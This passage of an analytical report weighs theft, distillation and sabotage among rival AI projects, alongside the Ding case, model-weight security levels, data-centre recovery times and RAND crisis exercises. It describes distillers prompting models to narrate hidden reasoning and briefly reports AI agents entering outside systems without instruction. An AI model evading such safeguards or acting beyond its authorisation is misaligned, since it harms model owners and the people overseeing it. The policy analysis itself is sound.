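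### How well the comparison fits AI

Spies could give the Soviet Union instructions for building a bomb, but it still had to produce the plutonium. An AI thief with access and a fast connection could copy the finished product, a model's weights, in hours. Theft should therefore be even more attractive in AI than it was in the nuclear age, at least to a rival with the chips to run the model.

Attacking an AI project should be less attractive for the same reason. Iran's surviving uranium keeps the estimated delay short, although Iran would still have to dig it out, enrich it further and turn it into metal. A surviving copy of a model needs none of this work, so an attacker would have to find every copy.

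Chips are more like the nuclear plants, because they are slow to replace and some countries depend on foreign suppliers for them. A Chinese laboratory that lost a large stock of smuggled American chips might be in the position of Iraq after 1981, when its supplier refused to help. An American laboratory could order more, so the same strike could delay it much less.

The number of targets also matters. Israel could stop Iraq's Osirak reactor project and Syria's reactor project by destroying one building in each country, but Iran's programme had many sites. American AI development is also spread out, because several companies are close to the frontier and each uses many data centres. A single national AI project in one place would be more like Osirak.

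Civilian status did not protect Osirak or the Bushehr power plant, which Iraq bombed repeatedly in the 1980s while it was under construction, and it may not protect AI businesses either. The laws of war even give nuclear power plants a special protection that data centres lack. But an attack on a data centre would be harder to justify, because an attacker can accuse a country that seeks the bomb of breaking its treaty obligations, while no comparable treaty forbids a company to train a better model. The attack would also cut off everyday services for customers in many countries, perhaps including the attacker's own. In 2007 President George W. Bush declined to bomb Syria's reactor because he expected "severe blowback" from attacking without warning or a public justification. A government that bombed a commercial data centre in peacetime could expect a stronger reaction than the one Bush feared.

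Timing may be the biggest difference between nuclear programmes and AI projects. A six-month delay was disappointing in Iran, where the programme is decades old, but America's whole lead over China in AI is about six months. An attack that would be a modest success against a nuclear programme could therefore erase an AI lead, at least until the damaged project recovered. This makes a single well-timed attack more tempting than one would expect from the nuclear record.

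Short leads also leave less time to decide whether to attack. The most successful attacks on nuclear programmes came early, but an AI project at that stage may look much like any other, so a rival would have to strike before knowing whether the project would produce a breakthrough. If the rival waited for better evidence, the lead might change hands while its officials were still debating. American officials discussed a paper on attacking China's nuclear sites in February 1964, and Rostow sent the revised version to the White House on 22 April. That interval is longer than the median time an AI model stays at the top of Epoch's index.

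## Reported cases of theft and copying from AI companies

Most public information about theft from AI companies comes from prosecutors, security agencies and the companies themselves. Some of their claims have held up at trial, but outsiders can't check the evidence for others.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Linwei Ding stole AI trade secrets from Google | Proven in court, though Ding is appealing |
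| Ding did it to benefit the Chinese government | A jury agreed, a judge overturned the verdict, and prosecutors are appealing |
| Six Chinese companies distilled American models on a large scale | Three American agencies allege it |
| The Chinese government knew about the distillation | The agencies think it likely but have published no direct evidence |
| OpenAI hired xAI's staff to get its secrets | xAI alleges it and OpenAI denies it |
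| A state stole the weights of a frontier model | No publicly confirmed case |

### The Linwei Ding case

Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. A 2025 indictment put the number of files at more than 1,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files contained plans for an AI supercomputer, not model weights. They described Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together to train a model.

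Ding was also working secretly with two Chinese companies. In June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, and in 2023 he founded Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting the company, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

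In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, which required proof that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Chhabria found enough evidence of theft but not of that intent.

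Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, in which he said he would help China reach an international level of computing power. But he applied in late 2023, after he had stopped copying the files that spring, and the judge ruled on what he knew or intended while he was copying them. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* adds that a Chinese company that receives stolen technology is not the same as the Chinese government.

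Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus one day in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the government is appealing the loss of the espionage convictions and Ding is appealing his conviction.

In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a start-up programme) and three companies linked to it. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denied investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions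 on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

The Google case proves that one engineer could take a great deal of valuable material from a frontier AI company. It doesn't establish that a state sent him, or that anyone built a supercomputer with what he took. According to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups*, the court filings don't indicate whether anyone abroad still has the information.

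### How distillation works

A language model writes by giving a probability to every word that could come next and then choosing one. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) In the classic form of distillation, a "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities of a stronger "teacher". Training adjusts the student to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = −Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*)

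Here *p*(*w*) is the probability the teacher gives to word *w*, *q*(*w*) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible words. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.

Suppose the text so far is "The patient has a fever and a". The teacher might give "cough" a probability of 60%, "rash" 30% and "bicycle" almost nothing. An ordinary document shows the student only the word its author wrote. The teacher's probabilities also show which other words would have made sense, so the student learns more from each example.

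A company that sells access to its model usually returns only the finished text. A rival can still train its own model on that text by assigning a probability of 1 to each word that appears and 0 to every alternative. The rival sends the company's model many questions in an area where its own model is weak, discards the bad answers and trains on the rest. It can also use the company's model to grade its own model's answers, then train its model to earn higher grades.

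The most useful answers show the teacher model's reasoning, because the student model can then learn a method that works on other problems, so American companies often hide it. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the American agencies accuse Chinese companies of getting around this by asking a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it has already given.

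### The accusations against Chinese companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both accused Chinese companies of distillation in February 2026. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes campaigns that used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges with the models. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which makes it easier to mistake for an ordinary customer's. Anthropic attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

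In April the State Department sent a cable telling American diplomats to raise the issue with other governments. The cable named the same three companies, according to TechRadar. The fullest official account is the September advisory mentioned earlier, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies allege that six companies extracted billions of tokens from American models and that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of how those companies develop AI. The table gives some details from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

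| Company | Models it allegedly distilled | What it allegedly wanted to improve |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | Reasoning, writing and legal work in R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o and others | Software engineering and mathematics in its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Claude models and GPT-5 | Customer service and agent tasks in Qwen |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini models | Its M2 model |
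| StepFun | Claude models and versions of GPT-5 | Coding and agent tasks in Step 4 |
| Z.ai | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies describe a well-organised operation in which companies allegedly bought access through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that hide where a request comes from. The companies allegedly spread requests over pools of accounts and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. MiniMax reportedly redirected its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

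American companies can't easily stop distillation because they want their products to be easy to use. Toner (2026) described this trade-off to the US Senate and said the companies' efforts to prevent misuse had had mixed success. The agencies recommend watching for accounts that run day and night or immediately reach their maximum usage. They also suggest secretly giving suspected distillers less useful answers, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). This is deterrence by denial, but customers who were wrongly suspected would also get worse answers.

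SecureWorld points out that the agencies think the Chinese government probably knew of the campaigns but present no direct evidence that it directed or coordinated them. If companies are copying for commercial reasons, better account checks may reduce the copying, but a state programme could turn to spies and hackers once the accounts were closed.

China rejects the accusations. Liu Chang, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington, called the September accusations a deliberate attack on the country's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the dispute as part of an American policy campaign and predicts that it will lead to export controls and sanctions aimed more directly at models and algorithms. The October sanctions followed the theft of Google's files, not distillation,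 but they show that the United States is willing to sanction Chinese AI companies.

### How much distillation explains

It is easier to show that a company queried a rival's model than to measure how much the company gained from doing so. Just Security raises this uncertainty about the gains, and the public evidence doesn't resolve it.

The quantities involved are small compared with the data used to train a model from scratch. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. A hypothetical ten billion tokens of distilled answers would be less than 0.1% of that. Distillation at this scale can't replace the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns language and general knowledge. It is more useful in the later stages, when a much smaller set of good examples can greatly improve how a model reasons, writes code or uses tools.

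The dates also complicate the case against DeepSeek. Most of the American models it allegedly distilled, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after it had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, so they could have helped only with later versions. This weakens the agencies' claim that V3's $5.6 million training cost is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure is misleading anyway, because it covers only the final training run and not the research and experiments before it.

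Z.ai's results suggest another limit to distillation. The agencies say it had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, yet its GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, an older model, in CAISI's unpublished coding test that summer. GLM-5.2 may have been finished too early to benefit, or distillation may have helped it more on familiar tasks than on new ones. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was also careful in describing the effects of distillation. He said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that "appear" to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

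Distillation can still be important. The agencies think it saves Chinese companies computing power, electricity and basic research, according to Asianet Newsable's *US agencies warn of China's 'industrial-scale' AI data extraction*. The earlier estimate that it closes about half the gap between Chinese and American models can be right even though the number of tokens is small, because companies choose the examples for their value.

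### Theft of model weights

No government or company has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. The known leaks are less serious. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA appeared online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. In both cases, the model's owner had already given other people access to the weights.

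RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights sets out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attack it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur attempt | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
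| 4 | A standard operation by a leading cyber power | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A state that feared a rival's decisive advantage would presumably treat a frontier model as a top-priority target for theft, so only RAND's fifth security level would be designed to stop such a state. RAND's researchers thought no company could yet reach that level and that companies would probably need government help to do so.

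Companies publish too little for outsiders to place them precisely on this scale. Anthropic gave one of the clearer descriptions in May 2025, when it strengthened its security for Claude Opus 4. The measures were meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states that targeted the company. That level of protection is roughly the third level at best, and Anthropic may have improved its security since.

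One of its measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights take up one terabyte, a thief could copy them in a little over two hours through a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the company limits outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, the same theft takes more than nine days, which gives the company much more time to notice. The limit works because the weights are such a large file, so it does little to protect a training technique that can be described in an email.

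### Copying and recruiting between companies

American AI companies also accuse one another of theft. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied secrets about its Grok model before he was due to join OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had recruited xAI employees to obtain xAI's source code and data-centre methods. OpenAI denied this and called the suit harassment.

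In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed that complaint but allowed xAI to file a new one. She found that xAI had made claims about what its former employees did, but had not adequately alleged that OpenAI told them to steal anything or used what they took. Prosecutors had a similar problem with Ding, because evidence that someone copied a file doesn't show who directed the copying.

Scale AI, which prepares training data, sued its competitor Mercor in September 2025. Scale AI said a former employee had taken more than 100 customer documents to his new job at Mercor. Mercor's co-founder replied that the company had no interest in the files and had offered to have them destroyed.

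Hiring a rival's employees is usually an easier way to learn what it knows than theft, and a company can do it without asking anyone to break the law. California, where many AI companies are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. An engineer who changes jobs can't legally take confidential files, but will remember which experiments failed and which are worth trying.

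No AI company is publicly known to have deliberately sabotaged another's training. Sabotage is much less attractive to a company than theft. Besides risking prison, a saboteur would have to share the benefits with its other rivals, while a company that steals a technique can keep them all. If one of six equal companies wrecked another's project, the victim's customers might divide themselves evenly among the remaining five, so the saboteur would get a fifth of them while bearing all the legal risk.

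AI companies also do business with each other. Google sells models that compete with Anthropic's, but it invests in Anthropic and supplies it with chips, so damage to Anthropic would cost Google money. Lawsuits also discourage theft and sabotage, since a court can order a company to hand over its emails and source code. The United States and China have commercial ties too, but neither can force the other to hand over its records.

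### Thefts that nobody discovers

Reported cases include only the thefts that someone noticed and chose to disclose. According to the indictment, Ding pasted material from Google's files into a note-taking app on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google found the main uploads only after it learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. By then, about 19 months had passed since the first upload.

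Ding pitched the stolen technology to investors, which a professional spy would not do. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". At the sentencing, however, he described it as "systematic" and "brazen". The theft still took a long time to discover, so spying by a careful intelligence service might go unnoticed for years, as Klaus Fuchs's did at Los Alamos.

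Companies don't always disclose the thefts they discover. In 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff that April but didn't tell the public or the FBI, because its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

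The public record is a poor guide to how common each kind of theft is. Distillation is probably over-represented because every request passes through the victim's systems and leaves traces in its logs. Theft by insiders or state hackers is probably under-represented, though a lack of evidence does not show that spying has succeeded. Some accusations may be exaggerated, because American companies and officials can use them to argue for tighter controls on China. Most of the record concerns American victims, and it contains little about what American intelligence agencies may have taken from Chinese companies.

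### What a thief gains

A stolen model loses value quickly. Capability now doubles about every four months, so a model stolen today will be half as capable as the leader's best in four months and a quarter as capable in eight. The thief can slow this decline by improving the model, but that takes chips and skilled staff. Ding's files would also have been most useful to someone who could obtain thousands of advanced chips.

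In the invented case of Alder and Birch, the effect of a theft depends heavily on computing power. Alder starts six months ahead, and its automated researchers double its pace. If Birch steals Alder's weights on the first day and can use them fully, the two companies start level. But Birch has far fewer chips, so it can run fewer copies of the automated researcher, and its pace rises by only 25%. The table gives the gap in months of progress at the pace before automation.

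| What Birch does | Gap after six months | Gap after twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 12 months | 18 months |
| Stops Alder's work for the first three months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Steals the weights but can't run any automated researchers | 6 months | 12 months |
| Steals the weights and raises its pace by 25% | 4.5 months | 9 months |
| Does the same, then steals the new weights after six months | 4.5 months before the second theft | 4.5 months |

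In this example, one theft helps Birch as much as a three-month stoppage, even if Birch has no spare chips for automated research. If it has some, theft helps more. But Birch can keep the gap small only by stealing again, and Alder may have fixed the security flaw by then. Birch also can't overtake Alder by stealing alone, because each theft can at best bring it level at that moment.

### Whether theft makes an attack less likely

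Theft could make an attack less likely by reducing what a follower expects to lose. In the earlier example of preventive war, a follower did better to wait if it expected at least 0.25 of the stakes in a later war, so one that expected only 0.1 chose to strike. Suppose a successful theft would raise that follower's share from 0.1 to 0.7, and a failed one would change nothing. A theft with at least a 25% chance of success would then raise its expected share to at least 0.25, so a plan to steal could make waiting the better choice even if it would probably fail.

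A thief also has reason to keep its target intact. If Birch's spies have access to Alder's newest models, an attack on Alder would destroy a source of technology and might expose the spies. A government has more reason to hold back if it expects to keep stealing useful technology than if it thinks the next model will decide the race.

The response to a discovered theft is also much milder than the likely response to a bombing. The United States has so far responded to the cases described here with a short prison sentence, sanctions on five Chinese entities, diplomatic complaints and advice on blocking accounts. For a government that wants to keep up, these consequences are minor compared with the risk of war.

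A hacker who can copy model weights may also be able to corrupt them, and Alder's engineers might find the intrusion without knowing which the hacker meant to do. Alder's government could then mistake an attempted theft for the start of an attack if it happened during a training run that seemed close to a breakthrough.

Theft also does little for a rival that can't use what it steals. A country without enough chips could know how Alder's system worked and still fall further behind every month. Stealing the model might even convince the country's leaders that a breakthrough they had doubted was real, removing the uncertainty that had kept them from attacking.

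## Assessments of how far sabotage could delay an AI project

A government that can't use what its spies steal may consider damaging the leader's project instead. Its gain would depend on how long the leader took to recover, and there is little public evidence on that. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI projects as relatively easy to sabotage, but an easy attack can still delay a project by only a few days. Barnett and Scher treat the effectiveness of sabotage as an open research question, along with how long a country would need to make its own chips or build a data centre.

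The most useful figures come from ordinary business, where analysts track how long buyers wait for new equipment. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates the wait for chips, buildings and factories. *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), covers electrical equipment and draws on the agency's survey of industry leaders. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article, summarises a later IEA report on AI and energy. ColoradoBiz, a business magazine, gives waits for power station equipment.

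| What a project might have to replace | Usual wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of AI chips | About 6 months | Epoch AI |
| High-end memory | 1 to 2 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| A data centre | 1 to 2 years | Epoch AI |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years | Epoch AI |
| A transformer that raises a power station's voltage for the grid | More than 3 years | ColoradoBiz |
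| A large power transformer | Up to 4 years | IEA |
| A new factory for advanced chips | 4 to 5 years | Epoch AI |
| A gas turbine | 5 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |

An attack might stop a project for much less time than these figures suggest. Much of the wait for a transformer is spent in a queue, and a laboratory could pay another customer for an earlier place. A damaged site may also need only a few new parts. But if an attacker hit several sites at once, their owners would compete for the same parts. Waits for some parts are already growing, and buyers of large transformers now wait twice as long as they did in 2021.

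### Training runs

A frontier model can take months to train. Barnett and Scher think that frontier projects are probably easy to see and disrupt now, because training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

Engineers regularly save copies of a partly trained model so that they can resume after a fault. The damage from an attack therefore depends on how soon they notice it. Suppose Alder plans a 90-day run and saves a copy every day. If an attack crashes the run on day 60, Alder loses at most a day's work, plus the time it takes to restart the machines. If a saboteur starts corrupting the training on day 20 and the engineers notice on day 60, they must return to the copy from day 20 and lose 40 days. If they notice only when the run ends, they lose 70 days.

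Most of the research could continue in the meantime. By the estimate mentioned earlier, final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024. However, Alder's staff might lose more time checking whether the saboteur had touched anything else.

### Large data centres

In September 2026 the largest AI data centre was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with about 946 megawatts of power for its computers. By November Amazon and Anthropic's site at New Carlisle had overtaken it with about 1,037 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene had about 824, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The order is uncertain, because Epoch expects about one estimate in five to be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

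Even the largest sites hold little of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 will have the computing power of about 1.8 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit) when it reaches 1,531 megawatts. Scaled by power capacity, its current equivalent is about 1.1 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the world's total at roughly 15 million H100 equivalents in late 2025. If that total has since grown 3.3-fold, the yearly rate given earlier, Colossus 2 has about 2% of it.

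A single company may depend much more heavily on one site. But companies also share sites. Anthropic was due to start using Colossus 2 in June 2026, so an attack there could hurt two American developers at once, though Anthropic would still have New Carlisle.

The large American sites that Epoch tracks take between one and 3.6 years to reach one gigawatt after construction starts. Epoch puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for the computing hardware. Rebuilding might be quicker than building a new site, because the owner would already have the land and permits. Speed also varies with effort. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, although Epoch thinks one to two years is more typical for a new data centre.

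Other American companies might fill the gap sooner than the victim could rebuild. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the 9% difference in power between New Carlisle and Colossus 2 equals about one month's growth.

A Chinese laboratory that lost its main site would probably have fewer machines to move to at home than an American one, though it might rent some abroad. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

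### Power supply

Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government on AI security, estimated in April 2025 that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could shut down a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that China makes most or all of many critical components. Gladstone expects China to delay replacement parts such as generators and transformers, especially if it thinks America is close to superintelligence.

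The public version of Gladstone's report leaves out how the attack would work, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The estimate is also for a fairly small site. At Epoch's typical cost, $2 billion buys about 45 megawatts of capacity, less than a twentieth of Colossus 2's. Companies build the largest sites in phases and across several buildings, so a fault in one building might leave the others working.

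Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that some sites, including OpenAI's Stargate, use natural gas turbines. These can make a site less dependent on the grid, but a destroyed turbine would be hard to replace quickly.

### Chip production

Advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan, and a new factory takes years to build. Destroying factories would therefore slow future growth, but companies could keep working with the chips they already own.

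If both countries' chip stocks stopped growing, a follower's delay could even lengthen. In the earlier calculation, a country with a sixteenth of its rival's computing power was about 14.5 months behind. With no growth in chips, it would have to make up that disadvantage through better algorithms alone, which would take about 30 months.

China's own factories might keep working, which would slowly reduce its disadvantage. But China also relies on American chips made largely in Taiwan, so attacking Taiwan's factories would cut off much of its own supply.

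### Key staff

The delay from losing key staff is the hardest to estimate. Epoch's figures exclude the time needed to train workers. The Iranian case doesn't help much, because Israel killed nuclear scientists in the same campaign that bombed nuclear sites, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Staff often move between American AI companies, so several firms may employ people who know similar methods. A secret government project that divided its knowledge among a few specialists would probably recover more slowly from losing them.

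### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

The best public evidence on recovery comes from Iran's drone strikes on three Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the Gulf in March 2026. The strikes damaged buildings and interrupted their power, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

AWS groups its data centres into "availability zones", so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The strikes took two of the three Emirati zones offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. After the first zone in Bahrain failed, AWS advised customers to move, and most had done so by the time disruption to a second zone made the whole region unavailable in April. AWS said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s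 AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

Amazon's forecasts became more pessimistic. At the end of April, it expected restoration to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. In mid-September, with the Bahrain region still unavailable, it said it would give its next update on the region in early 2027.

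By mid-September, six and a half months had passed since the first strikes, equal to the estimated American lead over China. Most customers, however, had already resumed work elsewhere. An AI laboratory might find it harder to move, since it needs a great many advanced chips at once and few owners keep that many idle. But AWS had to make its repairs during a war, so the delay after a single attack in peacetime might be shorter.

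In April Iran's armed forces also released a video warning that Stargate UAE, a $30 billion computing project linked to OpenAI, was a potential target. But this threat, too, was part of an existing war.

No publicly known attack on a data centre was intended to stop a rival's frontier AI breakthrough. Gladstone's report relays an account of an attack on a component that would have shut an American AI data centre for months if it had succeeded. The report does not name the site or the attacker, so this is weak evidence.

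### How much of a lead an outage could remove

If the leader's work stopped for six months while its rival continued at the same pace, a lead of 6.5 months would shrink to about two weeks. A complete stop is unlikely if the leader has other sites. In the table, the leader's progress is assumed to fall in proportion to the computing power it loses.

| Computing power lost for six months | Progress lost | Lead remaining |
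|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 months | 0.5 months |
| 50% | 3 months | 3.5 months |
| 20% | 1.2 months | 5.3 months |
| 5% | 0.3 months | 6.2 months |

The real loss might be smaller, because a laboratory would cancel its least promising experiments first. It could also move chips from serving customers to research. Suppose Alder uses half its chips for research and half to serve customers, then loses 30% of the total. It can keep all of its research going by cutting the chips that serve customers from 50% of its original capacity to 20%. Alder would then lose revenue and perhaps customers, but little research time.

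The loss might also be larger. Losing a fifth of Alder's total capacity could postpone the whole training run if the next model needed more chips in one place than any surviving site had.

The effect of sabotage also depends on what Alder and others already know. An attack that interrupts the search for a new method delays its discovery. If Alder has already found the method, it can rent chips and train the model again. If other American companies also know the method, one of them can take Alder's place, and America may keep its lead over China even if Alder loses its own.

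A six-month outage would therefore do the most damage to a secret project with one site and methods that nobody outside it knew.

### Protection and its costs

Keeping another copy of the weights is cheap, but it has to be far enough away to survive an attack on the first, as some of Amazon's customers in the Gulf learned when data centers there were attacked. Each extra copy also gives thieves another target, so a laboratory that wants protection from both attack and theft has to secure several sites to a high standard.

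Spare computing power is much more expensive. At Epoch's typical cost, a laboratory with one gigawatt of capacity would pay nearly $9 billion for a spare 20%, though it could use the extra chips for less urgent work until it needed them. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for more data centres to provide such redundancy, but notes that the United States would have to expand power generation faster and reform its permit rules. Building spare sites would also increase demand for transformers and other scarce equipment.

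Distributed training spreads one training run over several sites that have to keep exchanging results, which can slow the work. Suppose this turns a 100-day run into a 110-day one. If one of four equal sites fails halfway through and the others can continue at three-quarters of the speed, the run ends on about day 128. A run at a single site would be ten days faster without an attack, but it might have to wait months for repairs after one. Laboratories that worry more about falling behind a competitor than about an attack may still prefer a single site.

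Hardening means making a site more difficult to damage. The United Arab Emirates had planned a five-gigawatt AI campus covering about ten square miles of Abu Dhabi. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that officials now expect to spread much of it over several locations. Besides the underground halls and drone defences mentioned earlier, they are considering blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. Reuters, which first reported the plan, couldn't determine how much this would add to the cost or construction time. G42, the Emirati firm leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

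Adding such protection later may be impossible at some sites. Edouard Harris of Gladstone warned that dozens of data centres could become "stranded assets" that their owners can't bring up to the necessary standard. Companies in a close race therefore have to choose between building quickly and spending more time on protection they may never need.

### Working out who was responsible

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack and who ordered it. Investigators can usually trace a missile more easily than a cyberattack, because hackers can work through other people's computers and use widely available tools.

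*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes how AI agents broke into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026 and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli security firm that reported the attack, could not determine which AI model the attackers had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but did not name a source.

Even a successful investigation may take longer than an AI lead lasts. In August 2026 American authorities seized internet domains from a hacking group that had operated since May 2018 and whose employer had Chinese state clients. Investigators may have identified the group long before the seizure, but a government that suspected sabotage during a six-month lead would probably have to respond on incomplete evidence.

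Ordinary problems can also look like hostile acts. Gladstone's report suggests that longer waits for Chinese components will be a sign that China is quietly keeping them for itself. But high demand has already lengthened the waits for transformers, so a late delivery is weak evidence of China's intentions, and an official who already expected sabotage could easily give it too much weight.

AI agents also cause confusion. In 2026, agents that several companies were testing entered outside systems without being instructed to. If such an agent got into a frontier project, the victim might find the intrusion before the company running the test did. Alder's government could then blame Birch's for an attack that no government had ordered.

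## Crisis exercises and simulations

Researchers use crisis exercises to see how a government might respond when it doesn't know who has attacked it or how far ahead a rival is. Players take the roles of senior officials and discuss what to do about an invented crisis.

RAND runs a series of these exercises called Infinite Potential. Ten to 16 players usually act as the American president's main national security advisers, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who leads the meeting. An expert briefs the players on the crisis, and they discuss their options. They then learn of a new development and discuss them again. A session takes two hours and requires no preparation. The scenarios are set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics and technology have changed little unless told otherwise.

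Rich Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 sessions with nine scenarios in about a year. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

### A Chinese programme and an American breakthrough

One scenario, Two Moonshots, resembles the case of Alder and Birch. RAND ran it six times, and Predd and colleagues published the results in October 2025. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

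The players first had to judge whether these claims were true. There are reasons to doubt the Chinese timetable. At the typical cost given by Epoch, $200 billion would pay for about 4.5 gigawatts of data centres, more than four times the capacity of the largest American site. But large American sites take at least a year to reach one gigawatt. Unless China built much faster, most of the new computing power would arrive after the deadline.

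The American company's claim was also hard to judge because players defined AGI differently. Their definitions affected how much time they thought the government had to act. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage.

Many of the players' recommendations were about helping American companies. They often suggested investing more and relaxing energy regulations, and some saw a case for giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted an agreed way for the government and AI companies to work together.

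The players disagreed about China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about AI threatening humanity recommended speeding up American progress or acting against China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who expected a first-mover advantage wanted aggressive action, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Those procedures give officials time to object, and a rushed decision might leave no time for studies like the State Department's in 1964.

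It is unclear whether anyone proposed sabotage. RAND's summary of the exercise mentions "actions to counter China's AI progress", which could mean anything from tighter export controls to a cyberattack. It also reports that players considered options that might help American AI development but make a crisis with China less stable. Sabotage would fit that description, as would several milder measures.

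Nobody in these sessions played the Chinese government. In the second turn, an American company appears to have taken the lead, so China would have to choose whether to wait, steal or attack. The exercise is therefore better evidence of how a leader might treat a follower than of what a frightened follower would do.

### A cyberattack by an unknown attacker

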